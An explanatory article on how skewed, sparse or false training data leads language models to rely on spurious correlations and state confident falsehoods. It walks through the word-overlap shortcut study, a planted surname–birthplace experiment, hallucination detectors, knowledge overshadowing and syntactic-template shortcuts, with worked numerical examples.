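# Spurious correlations and plausible falsehoods in language models trained on poor data

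## How language models learn, and what counts as poor data

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by predicting, piece by piece, what is likely to come next. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on such models. Developers train them on enormous collections of text, mostly from the internet. Some of that text is false, some is trivial, and much of it mentions things in proportions that don't match the real world. Models trained on it sometimes rely on patterns that hold in the text but fail elsewhere, which researchers call spurious correlations. They also sometimes produce fluent, confident-sounding falsehoods, which researchers call hallucinations.

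### Predicting the next token

A language model processes and produces text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. Given the opening "The capital of France is", it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and a good model gives nearly all of the probability to "Paris". In pretraining, the first stage of training, software runs the model over the collected text (the corpus), compares each prediction with the actual next token, and adjusts the model's internal numbers to give that token a higher probability next time. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), this involves billions or trillions of examples and takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips.

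After "The capital of France is", "Paris" is both the likely continuation and the true one, but training uses only the likelihood. Suppose a corpus contains ten sentences that begin "From the Moon, the Great Wall of China is", of which seven continue with "visible" and three with "invisible". The wall is in fact invisible from the Moon. The pretraining loss for each token is −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A model that gives 0.7 to "visible" and 0.3 to "invisible" has an average loss of about 0.61, while one that gives them 0.1 and 0.9 has an average loss of about 1.64. Because training lowers the loss, it moves the model towards the false continuation.

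Nothing in the corpus marks the seven sentences as wrong. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) explains that pretraining text carries no true or false labels, and the model sees only examples of fluent language. Much of what people write is true, and where true statements outnumber false ones, the likely continuation is usually the correct one, which is why pretraining is useful for answering questions.

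A pretrained model continues text, which is different from answering a question helpfully. Developers turn it into an assistant through post-training. They train it further on examples of good responses, and reward it for outputs that people prefer and for correct solutions to mathematics or programming problems, where software can check the result. Some of this work produces reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) note in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that post-training also reduces some errors copied from the corpus, such as common misconceptions and conspiracy theories. An assistant may therefore correct the story about the Great Wall even if the pretrained model it was built from would repeat it.

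### Four kinds of poor data

People who blame a model's mistakes on "poor data" may mean any of four problems, and a fix for one may not work for another.

The most obvious kind of poor data is text that is false or damaged, such as a myth, a fabricated claim, or a page that a scanner misread. The Great Wall example shows how a model comes to repeat a falsehood. Developers can filter out or correct such text, and they already put considerable effort into filtering and removing duplicates. But a person or program has to recognise the falsehood first, which is the hard part.

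Trivial text may be poor training data even when it contains nothing false. The standard example is short posts written to catch attention. A model trained on many of them may produce similar text, with little reasoning in it. The remedy is to leave such text out of the training data or reduce its share.

Skewed text is harder to spot because every sentence in it can be true, and the fault lies in how often two things occur together. *Right for the Wrong Reasons* (McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen, 2019) describes an example from image recognition. A network could identify monkeys in their usual surroundings but was liable to label a monkey holding a guitar as a human, because guitars in its training pictures appeared with people and rarely or never with monkeys. Every picture was labeled correctly, so deleting errors would not have fixed the problem, which was a lack of counterexamples.

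Training data can also mention a fact too rarely. Albert Einstein's birthday appears in thousands of places, while an ordinary person's may appear once, in an obituary, or nowhere. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) call a fact that occurs exactly once in the training data a singleton. A model can learn spelling and grammar from millions of repetitions because they follow rules, but no rule connects a person's name to their birthday. OpenAI compares this to sorting pet photographs. A program can learn to tell cats from dogs if it has enough labelled pictures, but no number of pictures will teach it to determine a pet's birthday from a photograph.

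Cleaning the corpus does not supply a fact that is missing from it. The model has to look the fact up or indicate that it does not have it. In *Hallucination Detection and Mitigation in Large Language Models*, Pesaranghader and Li (2026) argue, in the context of the Canadian bank CIBC, that a fix should match the cause of the error. If a model gives last year's interest rate, they would connect it to a source of current rates, because retraining the whole model for such an error is wasteful and does not work well.

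### A shortcut from 2019

The guitar is an example of a spurious correlation, or shortcut, which is a pattern that predicts the answer in the training data but isn't what makes the answer true. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen looked for shortcuts in language, using the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another. "The actor paid the judge" follows from "The judge was paid by the actor" but not from "The actor was paid by the judge". All of its words appear in both of those sentences, so a program that answers "follows" whenever the words overlap will get the first pair right and the second wrong.

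Models of that period learned the task from 392,702 sentence pairs written by crowd workers. The researchers counted 2,158 pairs in which the words overlapped completely and the second sentence did follow, and 261 in which it did not. The shortcut was right for about eight in nine of these pairs. The exceptions were also weaker evidence against it than they look, because 133 of them had a negation in the first sentence but not in the second, as in "I don't care" and "I care". A model could handle those by learning a second shortcut about negation while keeping the first.

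To find out what the models had learned, McCoy and colleagues built 30,000 new sentence pairs from templates, with word overlap giving the right answer in only half of them. They tested four models, including BERT, which was then among the best available and scored about 84% on the task's usual test. All four were nearly always right where the shortcut worked. Where it failed, their accuracy was mostly below 10%, although random guessing would have scored 50%. BERT scored 0% on simple reversals such as "The doctor saw the lawyer" and "The lawyer saw the doctor".

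The difficulty of the new sentences seems unlikely to explain the models' failures. Crowd workers found them harder than the usual ones and averaged 76%, but their mistakes fell almost evenly on the two halves (75% and 77% correct), whereas the models' mistakes fell almost entirely on one. It also seems unlikely that BERT had no way of representing who did what to whom, because another researcher had shown that the same model was good at matching verbs to their subjects. McCoy and colleagues concluded that the failures came mostly from the training data. They added 30,000 pairs of the kind that the models had failed, about 8% of the original number, and retrained the models. The models then generally did very well, though one with no information about word order still failed where order mattered.

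In a further experiment, the researchers left out passive sentences from which the second sentence follows, but kept passive sentences from which it does not. BERT then scored 0% on the kind they had left out, probably because it had learned a new shortcut from the repair, that a passive sentence means "does not follow".

BERT was small by the standards of 2026, and the researchers had trained it for one narrow judgement, so its scores don't show how a current assistant would handle the same sentences. The method remains more useful than the scores. Researchers can still work out which shortcut would earn a high score, then write questions on which that shortcut fails.

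### Confident falsehoods

A hallucination is a plausible falsehood that a model states with confidence. In November 2025 Kalai and colleagues asked three popular assistants what "PGGB" stands for. ChatGPT's answer was "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth", Claude's was the name of an investment fund, and DeepSeek's was "Perfect Guard Group Buy". All three answers were wrong, and none included an admission of ignorance or a question about where the abbreviation came from. False text in the training data explains some hallucinations, but the same researchers proved that pretraining produces some errors even from error-free text.

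The PGGB answers are factually wrong, but a reader needs outside information to see that. Other hallucinations contradict the prompt itself. In their earlier paper, Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", and in ten trials it answered 2 or 3. Poor data is probably not the main cause, because the model receives the word as the tokens D, EEP, SEE and K rather than as individual letters. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from the same company, spelled the word out letter by letter and reached the correct answer, 1.

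How much a confident falsehood misleads people depends on whether the speaker's confidence usually matches their accuracy. This match is called calibration. For example, if a weather forecaster announces an 80% chance of rain on fifty days and it rains on forty of them, the forecasts at that level are calibrated. A fully calibrated forecaster is calibrated at every level. Calibration doesn't guarantee that forecasts are useful. In a town where it rains three days in ten, a forecaster who announces a 30% chance of rain every morning is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone decide which days to take an umbrella.

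To measure calibration, researchers group a model's answers by stated confidence, find the gap between average confidence and the share of correct answers in each group, and average the gaps, weighting each by the size of its group. Suppose a model gives 60 answers at 90% confidence, of which 45 are right, and 40 answers at 60% confidence, of which 24 are right. The gaps are 15 points and zero, and the weighted average is 9 points. This measure needs questions with known answers, but Pesaranghader and Li point out that it exposes a weakness other checks miss. Many detection methods look for signs of uncertainty, such as answers that vary when someone repeats the question, and a model that gives the same wrong answer every time shows none.

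Pretrained models tend to be well calibrated, at least on multiple-choice questions, but post-training can make their calibration worse. OpenAI's 2023 charts for GPT-4 showed that its confidence closely matched its accuracy before reinforcement learning and matched it less well afterwards. Calibration has partly recovered in later models. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 and found noticeably better calibration in the recent ones. It also tested whether models give higher confidence to the tasks they get right than to those they get wrong, which a forecaster who gives a 30% chance of rain every morning cannot do. This ability had generally improved on customer service tasks, but not noticeably on tasks involving web research and work with files.

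A model that can estimate how likely it is to answer correctly can abstain instead of guessing, by responding "I don't know" or something equivalent. A model does not need to know much to abstain well. OpenAI gives the example of a small model that has learned no Māori and can decline a question in that language, while a model that has learned some Māori has to judge whether it knows enough to answer.

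### Several steps, and exams

A compositional task requires more than one fact. To work out the answer to "In which country was the author of *Frankenstein* born?", a model must first identify the author, Mary Shelley, and then use that result to find her birthplace, England. An error in the first step carries over to the second. But a model can also answer "England" without taking either step if the novel's title and the country appear together often enough in the corpus, so we can't tell from the answer alone how the model reached it.

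A test score can be a poor guide to everyday reliability. If the test comes from the same source as the training data, a shortcut learned from that data can also work on the test, as it did for BERT. Most tests also count a single attempt at each question, while users need every attempt to succeed. A model that is right 97% of the time, with its failures scattered at random, gets four in a row right only about 89% of the time. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, measured this in November 2026 with 544 questions that people find easy. The five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try, but averaged 85.8% when they had to succeed consistently across repeated runs and close variants of a question. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers across the test. Rabanser and colleagues found something similar in models that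 carry out tasks with software tools. Over two years, accuracy rose much faster than reliability. Models often failed when repeating a task they had already solved, and for many of them, rewording the instructions changed the outcome. How much this matters depends on who checks the work. An assistant that fails unpredictably one time in ten may be useful to a programmer who reviews its output, but unacceptable in a system that issues refunds without review.

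## An experiment with surnames and birthplaces

The word-overlap shortcut that McCoy and colleagues found in 2019 had entered the training data by accident, so they had to count sentence pairs to measure its strength. In *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2025) at Tsinghua University planted a shortcut and set its strength in advance. They invented a population in which surnames correlate with birthplaces and trained language models on descriptions of it. They then tested whether software could distinguish the answers a model had learned from those it had made up.

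### The invented people

The population has 20,000 people, each with a first name, a middle name, a surname and six attributes: date of birth, birth city, university, subject of study, employer and the employer's city. One of them, Gracie Tessa Howell, was born in Camden, New Jersey, studied biomedical engineering at Buena Vista College and works for UnitedHealth Group. A computer drew the details at random, which is why her date of birth, 15 April 2081, is in the future.

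The researchers described each of the first 10,000 people in 50 different wordings and pretrained models on these descriptions. They then trained the models to answer questions, using 30 questions and answers about each of 5,000 of these people. They kept the other 10,000 people for testing. The models had the same basic design as GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model.

The strength of the correlation is a number between 0 and 1, written ρ (rho). For birthplaces, each surname is paired with a city. When the software creates a person, it assigns the surname's city with probability ρ and otherwise draws at random from the full list of cities, which includes the surname's city. If the list has *k* cities, the person's birthplace is the surname's city with probability ρ + (1 − ρ)/*k*. With 100 cities, this is 1% when ρ = 0 and 0.9 + 0.1/100, or 90.1%, when ρ = 0.9. At ρ = 0.9, a model that has learned the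 pairings can name a person's birthplace correctly about nine times in ten, even if it has seen no text about that person.

None of the training sentences is false, so the data are poor only in the sense of being skewed.

### The detectors and their score

To test the detectors, Wang and colleagues asked the models for the birthplaces of 2,000 people from the pretraining data. They then changed the middle names, so that Gracie Tessa Howell might become Gracie Yasmin Howell, and asked again. No one in the data has the new names, so any answer that named a city counted as a hallucination. The detectors had to tell the two groups of answers apart without access to the profiles.

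Some detectors use the probabilities that the model gives to tokens. Perplexity measures how improbable an answer is under the model. For an answer of *N* tokens with probabilities *p*₁ to *p*<sub>N</sub>, it is exp(−(1/*N*) Σ ln *p*ᵢ). A single-token answer has a perplexity of 100 if its probability is 0.01, and about 1.11 if its probability is 0.901. Entropy also takes account of the alternatives. It is −Σ *p* ln *p* over every token the model might have produced. A hundred equally likely cities give an entropy of 4.6. If one city has a probability of 0.901 and the other 99 have 0.001 each, the entropy is 0.78. The researchers also calculated entropy within a sliding window of neighbouring tokens, to catch uncertainty that affects only part of an answer.

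Other detectors need access to the model's internals. Attention is the mechanism that passes information between tokens, and the attention score summarizes the pattern of these links as a single number. A higher score suggests a hallucination. A linear probe is a small classifier that assigns a weight to each of the model's internal activations (the numbers it computes while processing the text). It learns these weights from examples labelled as correct or hallucinated.

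The researchers scored the detectors mainly by AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). This is the probability that a randomly chosen hallucination gets a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen correct answer, so it depends only on the order of the scores. Suppose two hallucinations score 0.9 and 0.4, and two correct answers score 0.6 and 0.2. The hallucination scores higher in three of the four possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. A perfect detector has an AUROC of 1, and random guessing gives 0.5.

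### What happened as ρ rose

When surnames carried no information about birthplace, some of the detectors worked well. Their AUROC fell as ρ rose, and at ρ = 0.9 most of them were of little use. Over the same range, the models increasingly gave nonexistent people the city associated with their surname, so the answers almost certainly came from the surnames.

The perplexity figures above may explain why. With 100 cities and ρ = 0, all cities are equally likely for a person the model has not seen in training, so the perplexity of its answer should be near 100, compared with almost 1 for a person it has memorised. At ρ = 0.9, the perplexity for an unseen person drops to about 1.11. A detector could in principle still distinguish 1.11 from 1, but the model will have memorised some people better than others, and even small differences in memorisation are probably enough to obscure the gap.

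Altered names such as Gracie Yasmin Howell differ by a single word from names in the training data. That similarity alone doesn't explain why the detectors did badly at high ρ, because the altered names were just as close to the originals at ρ = 0, where some detectors worked. Wang and colleagues also repeated the experiment with SmolLM2-1.7B, an open model that had already had ordinary pretraining. They trained it further on a mixture of web text and the invented biographies, and replaced the altered names with those of 2,000 random strangers. The detectors again did badly at high ρ.

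### Training the models to refuse

Developers can also try to prevent hallucinations through refusal training, in which they train a model on questions it has no basis for answering, each paired with the response "I don't know". Wang and colleagues did this with questions about people absent from the pretraining data. They then tested the models on 5,000 people they had been trained on and 5,000 they had not. They matched the names in the two groups so that an unusual name would not indicate that a person was new to the model.

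As ρ rose, the models refused fewer questions about strangers and correctly answered fewer questions about the people they had been trained on. One medium-sized model, examined more closely, almost never gave a wrong answer about the people it had been trained on. Nearly all of its lost accuracy came from answering "I don't know" to questions it could otherwise have answered. This is what one would expect if the model had learned to refuse but could not tell these people from strangers.

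Training a model to refuse on some attributes also did not make it more likely to refuse on the rest, even at ρ = 0, so it had apparently not learned a general rule about people it had no record of.

Larger models did no better than smaller ones in the range tested, from 100 million to 1 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts). Commercial assistants are far larger, so this is weak evidence for the researchers' broader claim that scaling does not help.

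### Questions about the real world

Nobody can set ρ for the real world, so Wang and colleagues needed a substitute. They put questions from SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions with one correct answer each, to GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3, GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-30B-A3B, all of which newer models have since overtaken. They asked each question ten times and took the most common answer. They then measured how closely the names in the question and the names in that answer were associated in Wikipedia, using the Jaccard similarity:

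*J*(*Q*, *A*) = |*Q* ∩ *A*| / |*Q* ∪ *A*|

Here *Q* is the set of articles that mention the names in the question, and *A* is the set of articles that mention the names in the answer. If *Q* has 200 articles, *A* has 300, and 100 are in both, then 400 articles are in at least one of the sets, and *J* is 100/400, or 0.25.

The researchers sorted the questions into five buckets by this measure. As similarity rose, the models rated their confidence higher on a scale of 1 to 5, and more of their ten answers agreed. The researchers also ran the detectors from the surname experiment on GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-30B-A3B, whose internals they could inspect. Every detector got worse as similarity rose, and most were barely better than chance in the top bucket. The researchers could not run the detectors on GPT-5 or DeepSeek-V3, which they reached only through an online service, so they have only confidence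 and agreement as evidence for those two models.

One question was which academic society elected the computer scientist Sarita Vikram Adve in 2020. The correct answer is the American Academy of Arts and Sciences, but the model answered the Association for Computing Machinery. In Wikipedia, the phrase "computer scientist" has a similarity of 0.0785 with the wrong answer and 0.0099 with the right one. The researchers concluded that the general link between the profession and the association had overridden the fact about Adve.

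That is plausible, but these results are harder to interpret than those from the invented population. Higher confidence is not a fault if the answers in the top bucket are also right more often. The falling AUROC is better evidence, because AUROC doesn't depend on what share of the answers is wrong. Jaccard similarity is also a rather poor stand-in for ρ, because it tends to be higher for pairs of names that are about equally common. If 50 articles mention a minor scientist, all 50 mention a certain society, and 5,000 articles mention the society, the link from scientist to society is about as strong as possible, yet *J* is only 0.01.

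Fame is a further complication, because famous names appear together in many articles for many reasons. In *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) gave two smaller open models, LLaMA-3-8B and Mistral-7B, 12,293 factual sentences to complete, such as "Barack Obama was born in the city of". They then blocked information from passing from the subject's name to the answer and measured how much the model's predictions changed. A large change meant that the answer depended on something the model associated with the name. "Chicago" would be an error of this kind, because Obama's name and the city often appear together. For an obscure person, the model may produce a city that has little to do with the name.

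Errors that depended on an association were more common for famous subjects. They made up 1% of LLaMA's answers about the least popular subjects, measured by Wikipedia page views, and 14% of its answers about the most popular. But fame alone doesn't explain why detectors miss them. When Cheang and colleagues compared these errors with correct answers, page views distinguished the two no better than chance (an AUROC of 0.48), so the subjects were about equally famous. The best internal probe still reached an AUROC of only 0.69 on these errors, against 0.93 on errors that did not depend on an association. After refusal training, LLaMA refused 82% of new questions of the kind that led to unassociated errors, but only 33% of those that led to associated ones.

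Part of this difficulty comes from how the researchers sorted the errors. They selected errors that depended on the subject's name as heavily as correct answers do on average, so these errors were bound to resemble correct answers internally to some degree. But the researchers also found the resemblance in other parts of the model, so the sorting probably doesn't explain all of it.

### Why a model that generalises uses the surname

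Wang and colleagues also gave a mathematical argument for a much simpler learner than a language model. In their model, names are points on a sphere, each labelled +1 or −1, as if there were only two birthplaces. In one region of the sphere, which corresponds to informative surnames, 99% of the points in each half carry the same label. Elsewhere the two labels are equally likely. The learner takes some labelled points and produces a function *f*, whose value at any point is its prediction. The size of the prediction, |*f*(*x*)|, is its confidence, and a detector flags a prediction as a hallucination if the confidence is below a threshold τ.

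In the informative region, the average label is 0.99 − 0.01 = 0.98 in one half and −0.98 in the other. In the coin-toss region it is 0. A learner that smooths over individual points makes predictions close to these averages. Its predictions are confident throughout the informative region, even at points it has not seen, but in the coin-toss region they no longer reflect the individual training labels. At the opposite extreme, a learner can store each training point and predict 0 everywhere else. Detection is then trivial, because any nonzero prediction means that the point was in the training data, but such a learner has generalised nothing.

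A language model presumably lies between these extremes, since it memorises many facts and also generalises. The researchers' main theorem is about learners that fit every training point exactly and still predict well on new ones. Under certain technical conditions, such a learner's confidence on unseen points in the informative region approaches 0.98 as the training data grow, so these answers eventually pass any fixed threshold below 0.98. To avoid this, the learner would have to ignore a pattern that predicts the labels.

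The theorem covers less than the experiments do. It concerns confidence, so it does not directly apply to probes of a model's internal states. It applies to neural networks only in the idealised case of an extremely wide network. It also does not cover thresholds above 0.98. A learner that fits its training points exactly has a confidence of 1 on each of them, so with enough data a threshold of 0.99 could still separate seen points from unseen ones, though their confidences would differ only slightly.

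The theorem's definition of failure is also open to question. A prediction of 0.98 corresponds to a 99% probability of the label +1, and +1 is correct for 99% of unseen points in that part of the sphere, so the learner has the right level of confidence.

### A good guess that counts as a hallucination

Suppose the software in the surname experiment creates 1,000 strangers with ρ = 0.9 and 100 cities, and a model gives each of them their surname's city with 90% confidence. About 901 of the answers will be right and 99 wrong. The model's confidence is well calibrated but the same for every answer, so using it to find the 99 wrong answers gives an AUROC of 0.5. A better detector would not help, because neither the model nor its training data contains any information about which strangers are the exceptions.

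Wang and colleagues instead measured whether a detector can distinguish people the model was trained on from people it was not. By that standard, all 1,000 answers are hallucinations, including the 901 correct ones. The standard is reasonable for someone who needs to know whether the model has any record of a person, but it makes the model look worse than it is to someone who only wants the best available guess. The real fault seems to be that the model answers "Camden", which sounds like a recorded fact, instead of "probably Camden, judging by the surname", which would tell the reader what the answer is based on.

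In *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, Yona, Geva and Matias (2026) recommend that models word their answers to show how uncertain they are. They argue that withholding every doubtful answer instead would discard too many correct ones. In published tests on realistic factual questions, detectors mostly have an AUROC between 0.70 and 0.85. Yona and colleagues simulated a well-calibrated model with a 25% error rate and an AUROC of 0.71. Reducing its error rate to 5% meant discarding 52% of its correct answers. The loss was still about 28% at an AUROC of 0.85 and became negligible only from about 0.95 upwards.

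### When a frequent fact crowds out a rare one

The models in the surname experiment had never learned the strangers' birthplaces, but an association can also keep a model from stating a fact that was in its training data. In *Knowledge Overshadowing Causes Amalgamated Hallucination in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2024) found that models trained only on true statements still blended them into false ones, an effect they called knowledge overshadowing. In one of their later examples, a model asked for a famous singer in North Korea answered "Kim Jong Un" because "North Korea" had outweighed "singer".

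To measure the effect, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *The Law of Knowledge Overshadowing*, trained models on pairs of competing artificial sentences, with one sentence in each pair between 2 and 100 times as frequent as the other. As an illustration of the competition, a model trained on far more examples of "Happy New Year" than of "Happy Groundhog Day" may continue "Happy Groundhog" with "Year". The rate of such errors rose with the logarithm of the frequency ratio, so going from 2:1 to 20:1 added about as much as going from 5:1 to 50:1. It also rose when the distinguishing word made up a smaller part of the prompt and, more surprisingly, when the model was larger. The researchers attribute the effect of size to larger models compressing their training data more, to the detriment of rarer facts.

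In the surname experiment, by contrast, the medium-sized model that Wang and colleagues examined hardly ever gave a wrong answer about people in its training data, even when ρ was high. Repetition probably explains the difference. Every invented person, including the exceptions to the surname rule, appeared in 50 descriptions, which was apparently enough for the model to remember the exceptions. Many facts on the internet appear far less often.

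Zhang and colleagues also showed overshadowing in a few commercial models of the time. When they asked GPT-4o for the probability that a dead cat in Schrödinger's box was alive, it correctly gave 0%. When they described the box at greater length and mentioned only once that the cat was dead, it gave 50%, the answer to the famous version of the puzzle. These are single examples, so we can't infer from them how common the problem was.

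To remedy this, the researchers hide one word of the prompt at a time and see whether the prediction changes. If hiding "African" in a question about a famous African researcher in machine learning makes little difference, the model was giving the word too little weight. The software then subtracts the log probability of each continuation without the word from its log probability with the word, which favours continuations that the word makes more likely. On the researchers' own test, this raised the accuracy of Mistral-7B from 21.6% to 49.5%.

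### Detectors that cope better

Wang and colleagues concluded that existing detectors fundamentally fail when correlations are strong. Other results from 2025 and 2026 suggest this is somewhat too pessimistic, although none comes from an experiment with a planted correlation.

A second model can help detect a model's errors. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, studied errors that a model repeated in all 15 fresh attempts at the same question. One common detector, semantic entropy, groups repeated answers by meaning and measures how widely they spread. On science questions with Llama-3.1-8B, it had an AUROC of 0.88 for errors that varied and 0.46 for errors that the model always repeated. An internal probe had an AUROC of 0.79 on the repeated errors, and 0.87 when the researchers combined it with a probe of a second model reading the same answer.

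The method works because different models tend to repeat different errors. Llama-3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions to which Qwen2.5-14B always gave the same wrong answer. But an association found across the whole internet should affect both models, so a second model may help least with the errors that Wang and colleagues had in mind. Tan and colleagues did not establish what caused the repeated errors. To save money, the method in *Verify when Uncertain* (2025) consults a second model only when the first model's answers partly disagree, so it would never check an error that the first model repeats every time.

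Better training examples can also improve a probe. In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) used a language model with web search to check the names, dates and citations in long answers, then trained probes on the results. On Llama-3.3-70B, a linear probe reached an AUROC of 0.87, compared with 0.71 for semantic entropy. They mainly targeted fabricated details, and it is less clear how well such a probe would do when the wrong answer is a real organisation, as in the question about Adve. *HACK* (2025) comes closer to that case, because it covers errors that a model makes with high certainty even though it has the correct fact. It reports that a simple probe-based method outperformed existing remedies once its training included such errors.

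In the most recent comparison, *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) tested 14 detection methods on Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B, both small by the standards of late 2026. They singled out errors that persisted through every rewording of the question and that the model never expressed doubt about. These made up 36% of the wrong answers. When one of the instructions allowed "I don't know", the share fell to 4%, because in most of these cases the model now expressed uncertainty at least once. Detectors based on uncertainty missed, on average, half of the remaining errors. Those that relied on the wording of the answer did worst on such errors and those that used internal signals did best, which supports looking inside the model.

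A system can also check the training data instead of relying on the model's confidence. *QuCo-RAG* (Min, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) searches a corpus of 4 trillion tokens for the names in each sentence a model writes. If two names that the sentence connects never occur near each other, the system looks up documents and has the model rewrite the sentence. For models trained on that corpus, this improved on the best competing method by 5 to 12 percentage points on questions that require several facts. It also helped GPT-5-chat, whose training data are not public. But finding two names together doesn't show that the stated connection between them is true. A sentence giving Chicago as Obama's birthplace would pass the check because the two names often appear together.

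## Sentence patterns that models take for subject matter

A sentence's grammar can hint at the answer, as a single word did in the surname experiment. *Learning the Wrong Lessons* (Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues, 2025) examines whether language models learn to connect grammatical patterns with subject areas, and whether those patterns can then outweigh the meaning of the words. In the paper's opening example, a model answered "France" both to "Where is Paris located?" and to "Quickly sit Paris clouded?", which has the same grammatical pattern but means nothing.

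### How a pattern comes to signal a subject

A syntactic template is a sequence of parts of speech that recurs in a body of text. Both questions about Paris consist of an adverb, a verb, a proper noun and a past participle. A template becomes a clue to the subject when it is much more common in one subject than in the text as a whole. Suppose a training set has 10,000 questions, of which 400 are about geography. The Paris template occurs in 200 questions, and 160 of those are about geography. A model that predicts geography whenever the template occurs will be right four times in five, regardless of the words.

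As in the surname experiment, the data are merely skewed. When someone phrases a question about food like a geography question, a model that infers the subject from the sentence pattern wrongly answers with the name of a country.

*Detection and Measurement of Syntactic Templates in Generated Text* (2024) had already provided some evidence that models pick up templates. Shaib and other researchers gave the open model OLMo-7B the openings of passages that appeared often in its training data. The model reproduced the exact wording 5.3% of the time and the sequence of parts of speech 6.4% of the time. The small gap comes from cases where the model changed the words but kept the grammar.

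### Seventeen relations with one template each

Shaib and colleagues built their own training data from Wikipedia facts so they could control which templates went with which subjects. They chose 17 relations, such as a place's country, a person's occupation and a film's genre, and gave each relation a single template. The data contained 21,606 examples about 10,225 people, places, organisations and works.

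The sentences are deliberately vague. The wording of "Catalonia is located in Spain" would show that the subject is geography, so the researchers wrote instead that one thing has "a fundamental association with" another. Only the template indicates which relation the sentence is about.

They then trained OLMo-2 models with 1, 7 and 13 billion parameters on these examples and had them complete sentences in five wordings. These are the versions for a place's country, with Catalonia filled in:

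| Wording | What changes | Sentence to complete |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | Nothing | Catalonia is generally understood to have a fundamental association with |
| Synonym | Words of similar meaning, same template | Catalonia is broadly accepted to have a significant connection to |
| Antonym | Words of opposite meaning, same template | Catalonia is specifically perceived to lack a superficial detachment with |
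| Disfluent | Random words, same template | Catalonia operates bleakly frozen to squeeze every purple happiness under |
| Paraphrase | Same meaning, different template | One would be correct to state that a fundamental association exists between Catalonia and |

The researchers also swapped sentences between relations. They might ask for a place's country with the sentence that had always introduced a genre, for example. If the models had tied each template to its relation, accuracy should fall. These are the shares of correct answers for the versions of OLMo-2 that had already been through post-training:

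| Model | Sentence taken from | Exact | Synonym | Antonym | Disfluent | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1B | Same relation | 0.93 | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.24 | 0.53 |
| 1B | Another relation | 0.42 | 0.40 | 0.41 | 0.25 | 0.44 |
| 7B | Same relation | 0.92 | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.22 | 0.75 |
| 7B | Another relation | 0.51 | 0.43 | 0.49 | 0.27 | 0.63 |
| 13B | Same relation | 0.94 | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.13 | 0.84 |
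| 13B | Another relation | 0.40 | 0.42 | 0.56 | 0.24 | 0.50 |

With the exact wording, the 7B model's accuracy fell from 0.92 to 0.51 when the sentence came from another relation. The 13B model had an even larger drop. The versions without post-training had similar drops.

The antonym column is the researchers' main evidence that form can override meaning. If the models relied on meaning, a sentence that denies a connection should not lead to the same answer as one that asserts it. Yet the 13B model scored 0.93 on both synonyms and antonyms. Using a sentence written for a different relation made a large difference.

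However, some of the antonyms are weaker tests than they look. To "lack a superficial detachment" is, if anything, to be attached, so the country sentence doesn't really reverse the original. Another antonym sentence, in which one thing "rarely connects to" the other, does reverse it.

### Was the template a bad guide?

The fall from 0.92 to 0.51 is hard to interpret because the swapped sentences do not specify which fact the researchers want. For "There is a fundamental association linking Catalonia with its corresponding", the expected answer was "Spain", and the 7B model wrote "province". This sentence came from the relation that says what kind of thing something is, and "province" is at least a kind of thing, so the model's answer fit the only clue its training had provided. Grammar may also have contributed, since "its corresponding Spain" is ungrammatical. In another case, the model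 connected the United Kingdom with England, but the expected answer was London.

The experiment shows fairly convincingly that a template can steer an answer when the words are ambiguous. It is much weaker evidence that a template would override clear words such as "located" or "eat", which the researchers deliberately kept out of the training sentences.

The disfluent scores also fit poorly with the opening example. After training, the three models in the table completed only 13% to 24% of the nonsense sentences correctly, even with the right template. Adam Zewe wrote in MIT News that models often gave the correct answer to complete nonsense, which describes the antonym results better than the results with random words. Paris is a poor example too, because a model could answer "France" just from the city's association with the country.

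It can be reasonable for a model to interpret a garbled sentence. Lupyan and Agüera y Arcas (2026), in *The unreasonable effectiveness of pattern matching*, replaced most of the meaningful words in various texts with invented ones, keeping the word order, the small grammatical words and endings such as "-ed". Given a passage about American law in this form, Gemini 2.5 Pro worked out that federal law overrides conflicting state law. Given a sports story published on the day of the test, which it could not have seen in training, it recognised American football from the remaining structure and numbers but named the wrong teams. These selected examples don't establish how often models succeed, but they show that grammar carries information about subject matter and that a model can use it well. A bare "France" seems wrong because it doesn't warn the reader that the question made no sense.

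### Tests on released models

Shaib and colleagues next looked for the same shortcut in models as their developers released them. They used FlanV2, a collection of training tasks that puts existing questions into a fixed set of templates. One task was to label tweets as positive, negative or neutral. Another was to judge whether one sentence follows from another, as in McCoy and colleagues' 2019 work.

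Nobody outside the companies knows exactly which templates were in most models' training data, so the researchers inferred which were familiar from the models' performance. They tried each question in every template and counted a template as familiar for that question if the model answered correctly, and as unfamiliar if it didn't. They then reworded both groups and compared the scores. With synonyms substituted, OLMo-2-7B scored 0.85 on tweets in familiar templates and 0.48 in unfamiliar ones. The corresponding scores were 0.69 and 0.36 for GPT-4o, and 1.00 and 0.44 for GPT-4o-mini.

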